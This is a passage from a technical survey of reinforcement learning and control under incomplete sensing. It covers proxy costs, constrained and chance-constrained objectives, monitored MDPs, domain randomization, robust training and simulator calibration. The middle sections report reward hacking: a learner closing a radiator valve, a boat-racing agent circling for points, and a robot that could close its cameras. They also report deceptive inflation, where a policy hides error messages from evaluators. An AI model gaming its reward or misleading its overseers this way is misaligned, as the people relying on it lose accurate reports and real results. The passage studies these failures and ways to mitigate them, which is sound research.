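$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;\min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}.$$

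In the earlier example with $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $H=1{,}000$, the bound allows failure at every step, but the sum is only about 368 because the policy completes 37% of runs without error and starts failing partway through the rest. A sensor fault that raised $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would increase the sum to about 901. If the policy recovered from each error at once, the same fault would increase the sum only from about 1 to 10.

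How far errors compound depends on the plant. In the heated room, the effect of one wrong command shrinks by 10% per step, so a command that makes the room 1 °C too warm adds at most 10 degree-steps of error, however long the run lasts. In the sampled version of Doyle's example, an uncorrected deviation in the measured variable grows about 150-fold in five seconds. Policies for the two systems could still have the same error rate when tested on single decisions.

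Interaction during training also reduces error compounding in problems with discounted rewards. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) cites an analysis of one interactive method whose error grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than with its square. For $\gamma=0.99$, that factor is 100 instead of 10,000. A policy trained in a simulator can likewise practice recovering from its own mistakes, but not from faults that the simulator leaves out.

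## What do reward and cost functions measure when sensors are incomplete?

Incomplete sensors can distort the score used in training as well as the readings a policy acts on. If engineers calculate comfort from a single thermometer, a policy that lets other rooms go cold can still score well, and training will favor it.

### Three ways to calculate a cost

Let $c(s,a)$ be the true cost of taking action $a$ when the plant is in state $s$. A simulator can add up the true cost:

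$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Engineers who work from a log have to use a stand-in $\hat c(o,a)$, such as the distance between a thermometer reading and its target:

$$J_{\text{meas}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(o_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If they also have a model of the plant and its sensors, they can use the belief $b_t$ to average the true cost over all the states that the readings leave possible:

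$$J_{\text{belief}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_s b_t(s)\,c(s,a_t)\Big].$$

When the belief is correct, $J_{\text{belief}}$ equals $J_{\text{true}}$ for every policy that acts on observations alone. Such a policy's command depends on the state only through the history, so the inner sum is the average true cost given that history. The two costs can still differ widely on any one day. The measured cost may differ from the true cost even on average, because $\hat c$ may omit part of the true cost.

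### A bedroom without a thermometer

Suppose a house has a low heating setting, which uses 1 unit of energy a day, and a high one, which uses 3. The only thermometer is in the hall, and it shows a comfortable temperature at either setting. The high setting keeps the bedroom warm, but at the low setting the bedroom is cold on a fraction $p$ of days, and each cold day has a discomfort cost of 6.

| | Low heating | High heating |
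|---|---|---|
| Measured cost | 1 | 3 |
| True cost on a given day | 1 or 7 | 3 |
| Expected cost under the belief | $1+6p$ | 3 |
| Expected cost when $p=0.5$ | 4 | 3 |

Low heating always has the lower measured cost, but its expected true cost is lower only when $1+6p<3$, or $p<1/3$. At $p=0.5$, minimizing the measured cost therefore selects the worse setting, with an expected true cost of 4 instead of 3.

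The belief gives the right answer only if the engineers have a good value for $p$. If they assumed 20%, they would calculate a cost of 2.2 for low heating and choose it. They could not find the error even with a very long log, because the hall thermometer reads the same whether or not the bedroom is cold.

A borrowed thermometer could correct them. Suppose the owner ran low heating for 30 days with a thermometer in the bedroom and found the room cold on 15. The best estimate of $p$ would be 50%, which favors high heating, although the 95% confidence interval would run from about 32% to 68% and just include one third. A permanent thermometer would help more. If it showed each morning whether low heating would leave the bedroom cold, a policy could use high heating only when low heating would not be enough, and the average cost would fall from 3 to 2.

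### Extra sensors and simulated costs

Designers of building controllers often can't measure everything they want the cost function to include. Thermal comfort, for example, depends on humidity and air movement as well as temperature. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) describes a home controller whose reward measures comfort by temperature alone, because the testbed lacks the sensor inputs for a fuller comfort index. The reward has no penalty for temperatures between 20 and 26 °C, so it treats a humid room at 26 °C as fully comfortable.

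*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) uses a fuller index for a seven-zone office. Its reward depends on the predicted percentage of dissatisfied occupants, weighted toward zones with more people, and on simulated total power use. Wearable sensors could measure comfort more directly. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) combines them with reinforcement learning but tests this in a stand-in environment derived from the wearable data, so the results do not show whether occupants of a real building would be more comfortable.

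A simulator can also calculate rewards that no real building could provide. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a heating and cooling policy relative to a simple fixed-setpoint controller, which the simulator runs at the start of each training episode. A real building could not provide this comparison because it cannot go through the same week twice. In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (2026), the reward includes the error in an estimate of the agent's state, and calculating that error requires the true state. Training with this reward took 6,115 episodes, compared with 2,507 for the task alone.

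If the bedroom is cold in half of the simulated runs with low heating, a policy trained on the true cost will learn to use high heating, even if it receives only the hall temperature. But what it learns depends on the simulator's value of $p$. If the programmers set $p$ to 20%, the policy will learn to use low heating and keep doing so in a house where the true value is 50%. Training with a true-state reward also does not guarantee a good policy, and it did not produce one for the satellite network trained with gyroscope noise.

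### How optimization exploits a stand-in

As *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out, a learner maximizes its reward exactly as written. Giving it more control over the plant can therefore make the result worse. Suppose the heating policy can also close the bedroom's radiator valve. Closing it cuts energy use to 0.5 units but leaves the bedroom cold every day. The learner closes the valve because this lowers the measured cost from 1 to 0.5, but the expected true cost rises from 4 to 6.5.

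Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, define reward hacking as a change of policy that raises the expected observed reward but lowers the expected intended reward. Closing the valve fits this definition. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case in a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The learned policy circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets. It scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

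A policy may also affect the sensor itself. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and could close its cameras to earn the reward. Opryshko and colleagues tested such effects on simulated robots. A four-legged robot received a false bonus when it moved forward with high contact forces, to represent an overloaded motion sensor. Another robot received one when its front end dipped at high speed, to represent the failure of an optical-flow sensor, which estimates motion from images. In both cases, a standard learning algorithm pursued the bonus at the expense of the intended task. Because the researchers built these faults into the reward, the tests show that a learner can find and exploit them, but not how common such faults are in real machines.

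Choosing a stand-in reward carefully cannot remove the problem completely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem about unhackable pairs of reward functions, meaning pairs where no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. If the set of possible policies is rich enough, as it is when a policy can choose its action probabilities freely, the two functions must rank all policies identically unless one of them gives every policy the same score. A second theorem shows that for a finite set of policies, under a mild condition, there is always an unhackable stand-in that neither gives every policy the same score nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Engineers can use this result by choosing among a few tested controllers instead of letting a learner search without restriction, but they still have to find a stand-in that is unhackable for those controllers.

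The weight on each part of the reward matters even when the sensors measure the right quantities. In Doyle's example, the weights also affected the stability margins. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained heat pump policies in a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels. The reward penalized energy use plus a weight $w$ times the number of degrees outside the comfort range. With the lowest weights, the best policy under this reward was not to heat at all. Not heating caused 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort in a two-week test, an average of about 7 °C outside the range.

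With the largest weight in the main comparison, $w=2$, the better of two learning algorithms reduced discomfort to 13 kelvin-hours, compared with 59 under a conventional controller, which also used more energy. Liebeskind and colleagues also cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. A reported energy saving is therefore hard to interpret unless the accompanying discomfort is reported too.

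### Limits on average and extreme costs

Instead of choosing a weight, engineers can set a limit. In a constrained POMDP, as *HASARD* (2025) defines it, the policy maximizes its expected reward while keeping each expected cost below a threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i.$$

One common method gives each cost a weight and raises the weight during training while the estimated cost exceeds its limit. Liebeskind and colleagues tried this with a discomfort limit of zero. The house sometimes started outside the comfort range and had no cooling, so no policy could meet the limit, and the weight rose to its cap of 100 in all ten training runs. The two resulting policies still left 7.5 and 12.7 kelvin-hours of discomfort, and they used 30% to 33% more energy than the corresponding policies with $w=2$. A hard limit can thus become a large weight whose size depends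 on the chosen cap.

A policy can meet its limit and still cause rare disasters, because the limit applies to an average. For example, suppose heating policy A leaves the house 1 degree too cold for one hour every night. Policy B keeps it comfortable on 99 nights out of 100 but leaves it 10 degrees too cold for ten hours on the other night, which could freeze the pipes. Both average 1 degree-hour per night, so either both meet a limit on that average or both exceed it.

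A chance constraint limits how often the cost may be high. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives the form

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\le d_i\Big)\ge 1-\delta_i.$$

If the nightly cost must stay within 5 degree-hours with at least 99.5% probability, policy A passes and policy B fails. If the required probability is 98%, policy B also passes, and it would pass however cold the bad night was. A tail constraint avoids this by limiting the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst cases. Over the worst 5% of nights, this average is 1 degree-hour for policy A and 20 for policy B.

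These constraints are harder to handle because whether a run breaks its limit depends on the whole run. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) therefore adds a record of the run so far to the state. A real controller could keep this record only if it could measure or estimate the cost while running.

Hidden states make any of these limits more expensive to meet. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares three policies in a small grid with some unsafe cells, all calculated from a known model:

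| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost (limit 0.692) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state, obeys the limit | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Sees noisy observations, obeys the limit | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Sees noisy observations, ignores the limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |

A policy that receives noisy observations instead of the true state earns 18% less reward when it has to stay within the cost limit. In certain unsafe cells, it tends to move toward the edge of the grid instead of taking the central corridor, because it cannot determine its exact position. Without the limit, it recovers some of the reward, but its cost is almost twice the limit.

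In this comparison, the planner knew the true cost of each state. If engineers apply the limit to the measured cost, unmeasured violations do not count toward it. The hall thermometer's readings would satisfy an average, chance or tail constraint on comfort while the bedroom froze. A safety rule outside the learned policy misses the same violations if it uses the same thermometer.

### Operating without a reward

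An ordinary fixed policy can run without a reward, but if nothing measures the true cost during operation, neither the policy nor its operators can detect a drop in performance. In the house with the cold bedroom, the only sign may be complaints from whoever sleeps there.

A reward signal can also contain a lot of information about the state. In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) trained policies whose only inputs were their past rewards and actions. In three simulated tasks, these policies achieved 66% to 95% of the performance of policies that received the state as input. Changing the colors in the simulated images had little effect on performance, because the policies did not use the images. In a simple task of moving a point to a target, a reward-only policy achieved 99% of the best possible score in one dimension but only 57% in six. The approach also needs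 a reward that varies informatively everywhere, and the tests were only in simulation.

Some fixed policies cannot work properly unless they receive the reward after deployment. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) discuss policies that must balance several objectives within each run. Their example has two objectives, which could be comfort in two rooms, and the final score is the lower of the two totals. The first step gives 4 points to one room at random. In the second step, the policy chooses which room receives another 4. If the policy has information about which room received the first 4 points, it can choose the other room and always score 4. Without that information, it chooses the same room half the time, scores 0 in those cases and averages 2.

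Now suppose that a different first step leads to exactly 3 points for each room. A policy that observes its rewards in training learns to take the gamble, because it can correct the imbalance afterward. Without the reward signal in operation, it averages 2, although the safe choice would have given it 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training a model to estimate the reward, and using its estimates both to train the policy and to run it. They cite work on physical robots that fold clothing, open doors and handle fluids, in which researchers calculated the reward using thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers, none of which a robot in ordinary use might have.

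### Learning when some rewards are missing

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give a general model of tasks in which the learner sees only some of its rewards. Besides the environment, the model contains a monitor, which may be a sensor, a person or any other source of feedback. At each step the environment produces a true reward $r_t$, but the learner receives

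$$\hat r_t\sim\mathcal{M}(r_t,\,s^{\text{m}}_t,\,a^{\text{m}}_t),$$

where $s^{\text{m}}_t$ is the monitor's state, such as whether a sensor is switched on, and $a^{\text{m}}_t$ is an action that affects it, such as asking for feedback. The result may be a special symbol that means "no reward observed". The learner still has to maximize the true reward, plus any reward or cost of monitoring. If a household robot spills water while the owner is out, for example, the spill is just as bad as if the owner had seen it.

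Because of the monitor, a learner may have to do something during training that the finished policy should avoid. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a task in which pressing a button turns on monitoring but incurs a penalty. The best policy never presses the button, but the learner has to press it during training to find out which actions earn a reward. The borrowed bedroom thermometer serves the same purpose as the button.

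Some rewards can't be observed no matter how much a learner explores. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that first tries to observe every reward it can, then assumes the worst about the rest. They prove that it comes close to the best worst-case policy after a limited number of steps, and it learned faster than an earlier method in more than four dozen small test problems. In the house example, such a learner would assume that low heating always leaves the bedroom cold, at a total cost of 7, and would choose high heating, which costs 3. High heating is the better choice when $p=0.5$, but if the bedroom were cold on only 10% of days, low heating would cost 1.6 on average.

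### Learned reward estimates

A neural network can estimate missing rewards from observed ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. In one test, the robot could accept a small penalty to observe its reward. A policy that learned from estimated rewards soon stopped accepting the penalty and came close to the best possible score. When the learner treated missing rewards as zero, the policy kept accepting the penalty at every step.

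In another test, the robot observed rewards only in the left half of the room. The network's reward estimates were about equally accurate in both halves, and the robot watered plants properly in both. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half and penalized the robot for watering them, but the robot never observed the penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The network had learned that watering dry plants is good, and none of the observed rewards showed that cacti are different.

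They then trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points and optimized the policy for the most pessimistic estimates. Of the unfamiliar plant types, the robot had previously watered one the most. It now watered that type about one fifth as often, and it watered familiar plants slightly more. This time the monitored half also contained cacti, so the networks had learned that watering can be harmful. The method relies on disagreement between the networks, so it can fail if they all produce the same wrong estimate.

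Learned estimates can also protect training from a faulty reward sensor. When an observed reward differs clearly from the estimate, the method of Opryshko and colleagues makes two temporary copies of the learner, trains one with the new experience and one without, and scores both with the current estimates. The learner keeps the experience only if including it does not lower the score. In seven simulated tasks, including the two robots with faulty sensors, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as with the standard algorithm.

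The method needs initial data free of reward hacking, and it cannot correct errors the estimator has already learned. One task shows how incomplete sensors limit the method. In a simulated garden, a bucket made every tomato plant appear watered. The method stopped the learner from exploiting the bucket only when it scored the copies with a model that tracked the garden's true state. Similarly, an estimator trained on hall temperatures could reject a sudden false reading, but it would never learn that the bedroom was cold.

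### Rewards from people who see only part of a run

Engineers can also learn a reward by asking people which of two runs they prefer, but those people may have seen only part of each run. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show that the standard method then learns a reward for how good a run looks to the evaluators. They prove that if the learned reward leads to a worse policy than the true reward would, and each run always produces the same observations, the policy has at least one of two defects. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes evaluators overestimate its results more than the best policy would, for example by hiding error messages during a software installation. In overjustification, it sacrifices real performance to keep evaluators from underestimating its results, for example by producing needlessly long installation logs. A heating policy that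 sacrificed the bedroom to keep the hall perfect would be an example of deceptive inflation if evaluators saw only the hall temperature. In three of four small simulated cases where the standard method had failed, knowing exactly what the evaluators believed about the unseen parts led to the best policy. In the fourth, different reward functions would have produced the same preferences, so even unlimited feedback could not have identified the right one.

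## How far does training on many variations or worst cases protect a fixed policy?

Designers rarely know a plant's exact parameters, and the parameters can change after deployment, so they can train a policy on a set of simulated plants instead of one. This can protect a fixed policy against differences that the set contains. It usually lowers performance somewhat on the plant the designers consider most likely, and there is no guarantee for plants outside the set.

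### Average and worst case

Let $\xi$ stand for everything that varies between the simulated plants, such as mass, friction and delay, and let $J(\pi;\xi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on plant $\xi$. Domain randomization maximizes the average over a distribution $p$ that the designers choose:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big].$$

Robust training maximizes the reward on the worst plant in a set $\Xi$:

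$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi} J(\pi;\xi).$$

Training for average performance across many plants is easier than training for the worst case. The simulator draws a new plant for each training run, and the learning algorithm stays the same. Robust training has to search for the worst plant, and which plant is worst can change whenever the policy does.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces domain randomization in robotics to a 2017 network that located real objects to within about 1.5 cm after training only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. In 2019, a robot hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube after training with automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges of the varied parameters as the policy improves. *Physical AI* notes that this method still varies only the parameters that designers selected.

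A policy that performs well on average can still fail on a few plants. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Compliant Bipedal Locomotion on Torque Sensor-Less Gear-Driven Humanoid* (2022) describes policies trained with randomized simulation parameters that worked for most parameter values but failed for some, including values close to those of the real robot.

### A pump of unknown strength

Let $x_t$ be the difference between a tank's water level and its target, $u_t$ the command to a pump that can add or remove water, and $b$ the pump's strength:

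$$x_{t+1}=x_t+b\,u_t,\qquad u_t=-k\,x_t.$$

Each step then multiplies the error by $1-bk$. If $b=1$, a gain of $k=1$ removes the whole error in one step. If $b$ is actually 2, the same gain multiplies the error by $-1$, so the level jumps back and forth around the target forever.

Suppose the designers know only that $b$ lies between 0.5 and 2. A larger $k$ helps with a weak pump and does harm with a strong one, so the best worst-case gain makes the two extremes equally bad:

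$$1-0.5k=2k-1,\qquad k=0.8.$$

At either extreme, 60% of the error remains after each step, so it takes about nine steps to reduce the error to 1% of its initial value. At $b=1$, 20% remains after each step, whereas $k=1$ would leave none.

A wider range of $b$ slows error correction further. If $b$ may lie anywhere between 0.25 and 4, the best gain is about 0.47. At the extremes, 88% of the error remains after each step, and reducing it to 1% takes 37 steps. Even at $b=1$, 53% remains after each step.

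The protection also fails if $b$ is too large. With $k=0.8$, the error stops shrinking when $b$ reaches 2.5 and grows beyond that. The training may not protect against changes in properties that the designers did not vary. If the readings arrive two steps late, a gain of 0.8 makes the oscillations grow even at $b=1$, as in the earlier example of late readings.

Domain randomization gives a similar gain here if all values of $b$ between 0.5 and 2 are equally likely. The gain that minimizes the average squared error after one step is then about 0.71, which leaves 64% of the error at $b=0.5$ and 43% at $b=2$. But the result depends on the probabilities, which designers often have to guess. If 98% of the training pumps have $b=1$ and 2% have $b=2$, the gain that minimizes the average squared error is 0.96. Each step then removes nearly all the error for the common pump but leaves 92% of it for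 the rare one.

### Guarantees for linear plants

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to design a controller from a limited number of experiments. In one example, the error grows by 5% per step without control, but the designers estimate 1%. A controller optimized for that estimate acts too weakly, so the error still grows by about 0.8% per step. A robust controller designed for a suitable range of growth rates that includes the true one stabilizes the system.

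With enough data, domain randomization approaches the best possible control cost at the fastest achievable rate, if designers narrow the distribution as their estimate improves. The proven bound for robust control is looser, and Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that its caution does worsen performance. In simulations of a plant with three state variables, both methods stabilized the plant with fewer experiments than a controller designed as if the estimate were exact, though this advantage with little data has been proven only for robust control. Once more data were available, domain randomization did better than robust control.

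Minimizing the average cost across plants is safer in these problems than in many simulators. Each plant's cost is a long-run average with no upper limit, so the average across plants becomes infinite if the controller fails to stabilize a set of plants with positive probability. In a training run of fixed length with bounded rewards, failure on a rare plant lowers the average reward only slightly.

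Robust control can also state how large a model error the controller tolerates. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, use a game between a controller with gain $K$ and the most harmful disturbance $w$:

$$\min_K\max_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t-\gamma^2\,w_t^\top w_t\big)\Big].$$

The first two terms are the usual quadratic cost, and the third limits how large a disturbance is worthwhile. The resulting controller keeps the loop stable for any model error of size up to $1/\gamma$, measured by its greatest amplification at any frequency. A smaller $\gamma$ protects against larger errors, but each plant has a minimum $\gamma$ below which the problem has no solution.

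Both papers assume that the controller measures the full state. When a measurement is missing, the margins can be tiny, though training with random gains widened them in Doyle's example.

### Racing drones

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the benefits and costs of randomization on two real racing drones, a 3-inch and a 5-inch model. They estimated each drone's parameters from manual flights, then trained separate policies with each parameter varied by up to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. They also trained a general policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones. The policies had no memory, and an external camera system helped to measure position. Each policy made three 12-second flights around a figure-eight track, and the team repeated each flight in simulation. The table gives the number of gates passed per flight:

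| Variation in training | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |
| General policy | 42 | 31 | 53 | 46 |

The policies trained without randomization earned the highest rewards in simulation but failed on both real drones. Policies trained with 10% randomization earned the highest reward in real flight on both drones. With more randomization, the policies flew more slowly, and the 5-inch drone's average speed fell from about 8.7 m/s at 10% to 7.0 m/s at 30%. With only three flights per policy, the small differences between 10% and 20% may be due to chance, but the failure at 0% is clear.

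Policies trained for either the 3-inch or the 5-inch drone crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated runs on the other, even with 30% variation in training. The 5-inch drone responds to pitch commands more than twice as strongly as the 3-inch one, so it lies far outside that range. The general policy flew both drones, but on the 3-inch drone it passed about a fifth fewer gates than the best specialized policy.

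### Searching for the worst plant

A policy with memory can do better than a single compromise, because the plant's responses help identify which plant it is. In the tank, the response to the first command would reveal $b$. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) combines memory with robust training. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs that share their states, actions and observations but differ in their transition models or rewards. One of them is the real plant, which stays the same throughout a run. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward on its worst plant.

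The policy has a small number of memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the probabilities of the next action and the next node, so training shapes both what the policy does and what it remembers. The algorithm, RFPG, alternates between two steps:

1. It finds the plant on which the current policy does worst. Verification software merges the parts that many plants have in common, which avoids checking each plant separately.
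2. It improves the policy on that plant with ten gradient steps.

The same procedure would work on the tank. At $k=1$, the worst pump has $b=2$, so the algorithm lowers $k$. Once $k$ falls below 0.8, the worst pump has $b=0.5$, so the algorithm raises $k$. As the steps shrink, $k$ settles at 0.8. In larger problems, improving the policy for one plant can make it much worse for another, so RFPG keeps the best policy it has found. RFPG may miss the best possible policy, but the worst-case score it calculates for the policy it keeps holds for every plant in the set.

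In a small example, a robot crosses a grid with an obstacle in one of three locations. Wind sometimes pushes the robot off course, and its only sensor detects whether the obstacle is in its current row. Each policy optimized for one location hits the obstacle at least once on average in one of the other two locations. RFPG's policy, with two memory nodes, has at most about a 2% chance of hitting it in any of the three.

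Galesloot and colleagues then tested RFPG and four baselines on six larger problems, giving each method ten plants from the full set and up to an hour of computing time. Some baselines optimized a policy for each plant and kept the most robust one, while others optimized the average over the ten. The table shows scores on the worst plant in the full set, relative to a score of 1 for RFPG trained on all the plants. Higher is better.

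| Problem | Number of plants | Best baseline, ten plants | RFPG, ten plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles(10,2) | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles(8,5) | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

With the same ten plants, RFPG beat the best baseline on five of the six problems. Training on the full set helped on the three largest problems, but on Avoid it did worse than training on ten plants, so more variety does not always help when computing time is limited.

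The team also tried choosing a random plant in each round instead of the worst one, which resembles domain randomization. This worked nearly as well on Network but much worse on DPM, where a random draw from 131,000 plants seldom yields one that matters. The comparison somewhat favors RFPG, because the score is worst-case performance, which only RFPG optimizes directly. Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) acknowledges that all the tests used simulated problems with discrete states and that real deployment will require methods for continuous ones.

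### Calibrating the simulator

Engineers can also reduce the uncertainty by measuring the real plant and adjusting the simulator to match. If they measured $b=2$ for the pump, they could set $k=0.5$ and remove the whole error in one step.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested measurement and wider training variation on a simulated pendulum whose mass and length were hidden from the learner. Without measurements, policies scored between −717 and −771, where higher is better, and training on a wide range that included the true values gave −749. Ten measured runs raised the score to −344, and fifty raised it only to −337. Once measurements were available, wider variation around the estimate never helped, and the widest band lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

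These conditions favored calibration because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator's equations were exactly right. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful when the equations leave something out, such as friction or delay. About five runs were enough with half the sensor noise, but close to fifty were needed with twice as much.

Evidence from real robots is more mixed. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) found that a four-legged robot could walk at several speeds and gaits without randomized dynamics in training, and that randomization did not make up for some poor design choices. The 2022 humanoid study also succeeded without randomization, after collecting data from five seconds of squatting and ten short trials on the robot.

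Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, calibrated simulators for more than ten robots. They hung up each robot, moved its joints at gradually increasing frequencies and recorded the joint positions, which took about 20 seconds per robot. A search over 4,096 parallel simulations then found the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, plus one overall delay. Policies trained in these simulators walked on the real robots without any randomization of the joint dynamics, though the team still varied terrain, ground friction and pushes during training. On the four-legged ANYmal, a policy trained without calibration failed within about three seconds.

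The calibrated ANYmal used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than an earlier version of the robot running an older policy. Bjelonic and colleagues attribute the saving to straighter legs, which an accurate simulator made possible. The newer robot's policy was also trained with a different reward, and the robot walked on a cooler day, so calibration may not account for all of the saving.

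Ferede and colleagues had also calibrated their simulator, but their drones still failed without randomization, probably because their model left out more of what mattered at high speed. They present randomization as an alternative to more modeling work, with a small loss in performance.

Calibration, like a policy, cannot distinguish between conditions that produce the same readings. If Bjelonic and colleagues had fitted the joint controller's gains along with inertia and damping, many combinations would have matched the data equally well, so they treated the gains as known. Calibration also describes the plant only as it was when measured. Wear and temperature change the parameters later, so Bjelonic and colleagues suggest adjusting them during operation.

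The two approaches work well together when engineers calibrate what stays constant and randomize what varies or remains uncertain. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) fits the stiffness and damping of a robot's joints to recorded motion but trains with a wide range of object masses and friction. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calibrates the camera's position and then varies it slightly. Real data can also set the randomization ranges. SimOpt adjusts the distribution of simulation parameters until simulated runs resemble real ones. It needs no reward from the real robot, which helps when the sensors cannot measure one.

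Choosing the ranges of variation to train on is still partly guesswork. *Emergent Dexterity* reports that its ranges were not extensively tuned, and *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) warns that the real system is not guaranteed to fall within the chosen ranges.

### A gripper that gives way

Designers can also change the hardware so that an error does less harm. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) tested one policy for picking up objects, trained with domain randomization and a rigid simulated gripper, on both a rigid gripper and a compliant one, which bends on contact. When the real table was 6 mm too high, the policy lifted the object in 36.7% of trials with the rigid gripper and 63.3% with the compliant one. Safety stops fell from 53.3% to 16.7% of trials.

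A position error produces less force with a compliant gripper than with a stiff one. If a gripper pushes 6 mm too far against a table, it exerts 60 newtons at a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimeter, but only 6 newtons at a stiffness of 1. The policy therefore does not need to detect or respond to the error. Compliance generally helped in Hughes's other tests with changed surroundings and unfamiliar objects, but more than a third of attempts still failed with the raised table.

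## Can a policy adapt through memory while its weights stay fixed?

A policy with fixed weights can use its memory to identify the plant it is controlling. It can then succeed where no single compromise setting would, if training prepared it for the conditions it encounters and those conditions can be identified from the sensor readings.

### Commands that may work backward

Let $x_t$ be an error that the policy should bring to zero, and $u_t$ its command:

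$$x_{t+1}=x_t+b\,u_t.$$

The number $b$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and stays the same throughout a run, like the direction of a motor that may have been wired backward. Under the rule $u_t=-k\,x_t$, each step multiplies the error by $1-bk$. Any positive $k$ makes the error grow if $b=-1$, any negative $k$ makes it grow if $b=1$, and $k=0$ leaves it unchanged. Unlike the pump of unknown strength, this plant therefore has no compromise gain that shrinks the error for both values of $b$.

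A policy that remembers its last reading and command needs only two steps. Suppose the error is 1 and the policy makes a small test move, $u=0.1$. The next error is 1.1 if $b=1$ and 0.9 if $b=-1$. The policy can then calculate

$$b=\frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{u_t}$$

and remove the whole error with the command $-x_{t+1}/b$. The formulas stay the same on both plants, and only the numbers in memory differ.

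The policy could instead guess that $b=1$ and command −1 immediately. This removes the error at once half the time. Otherwise, the error doubles to 2 before the policy corrects it. The sum of squared errors averages 3 with guessing and is about 2 with the small test.

### Limited data as a hidden state

In this example the designers know both possibilities. A policy trained on limited data faces a similar problem even if its sensors measure the full state, because several plants may fit the data equally well. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, call the resulting task an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

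To construct it, start with a prior distribution over possible plants $\mathcal{M}$ and update it with the training data $\mathcal{D}$. At the start of each run, draw one plant from the result, $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$, and keep it for the whole run. The policy observes the plant's state but not which plant it is. The objective is the average reward over the plants that remain possible:

$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big].$$

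If the prior is right, this average equals the policy's expected performance on the real plant. During a run, the history $h_t$ changes the probability of each plant:

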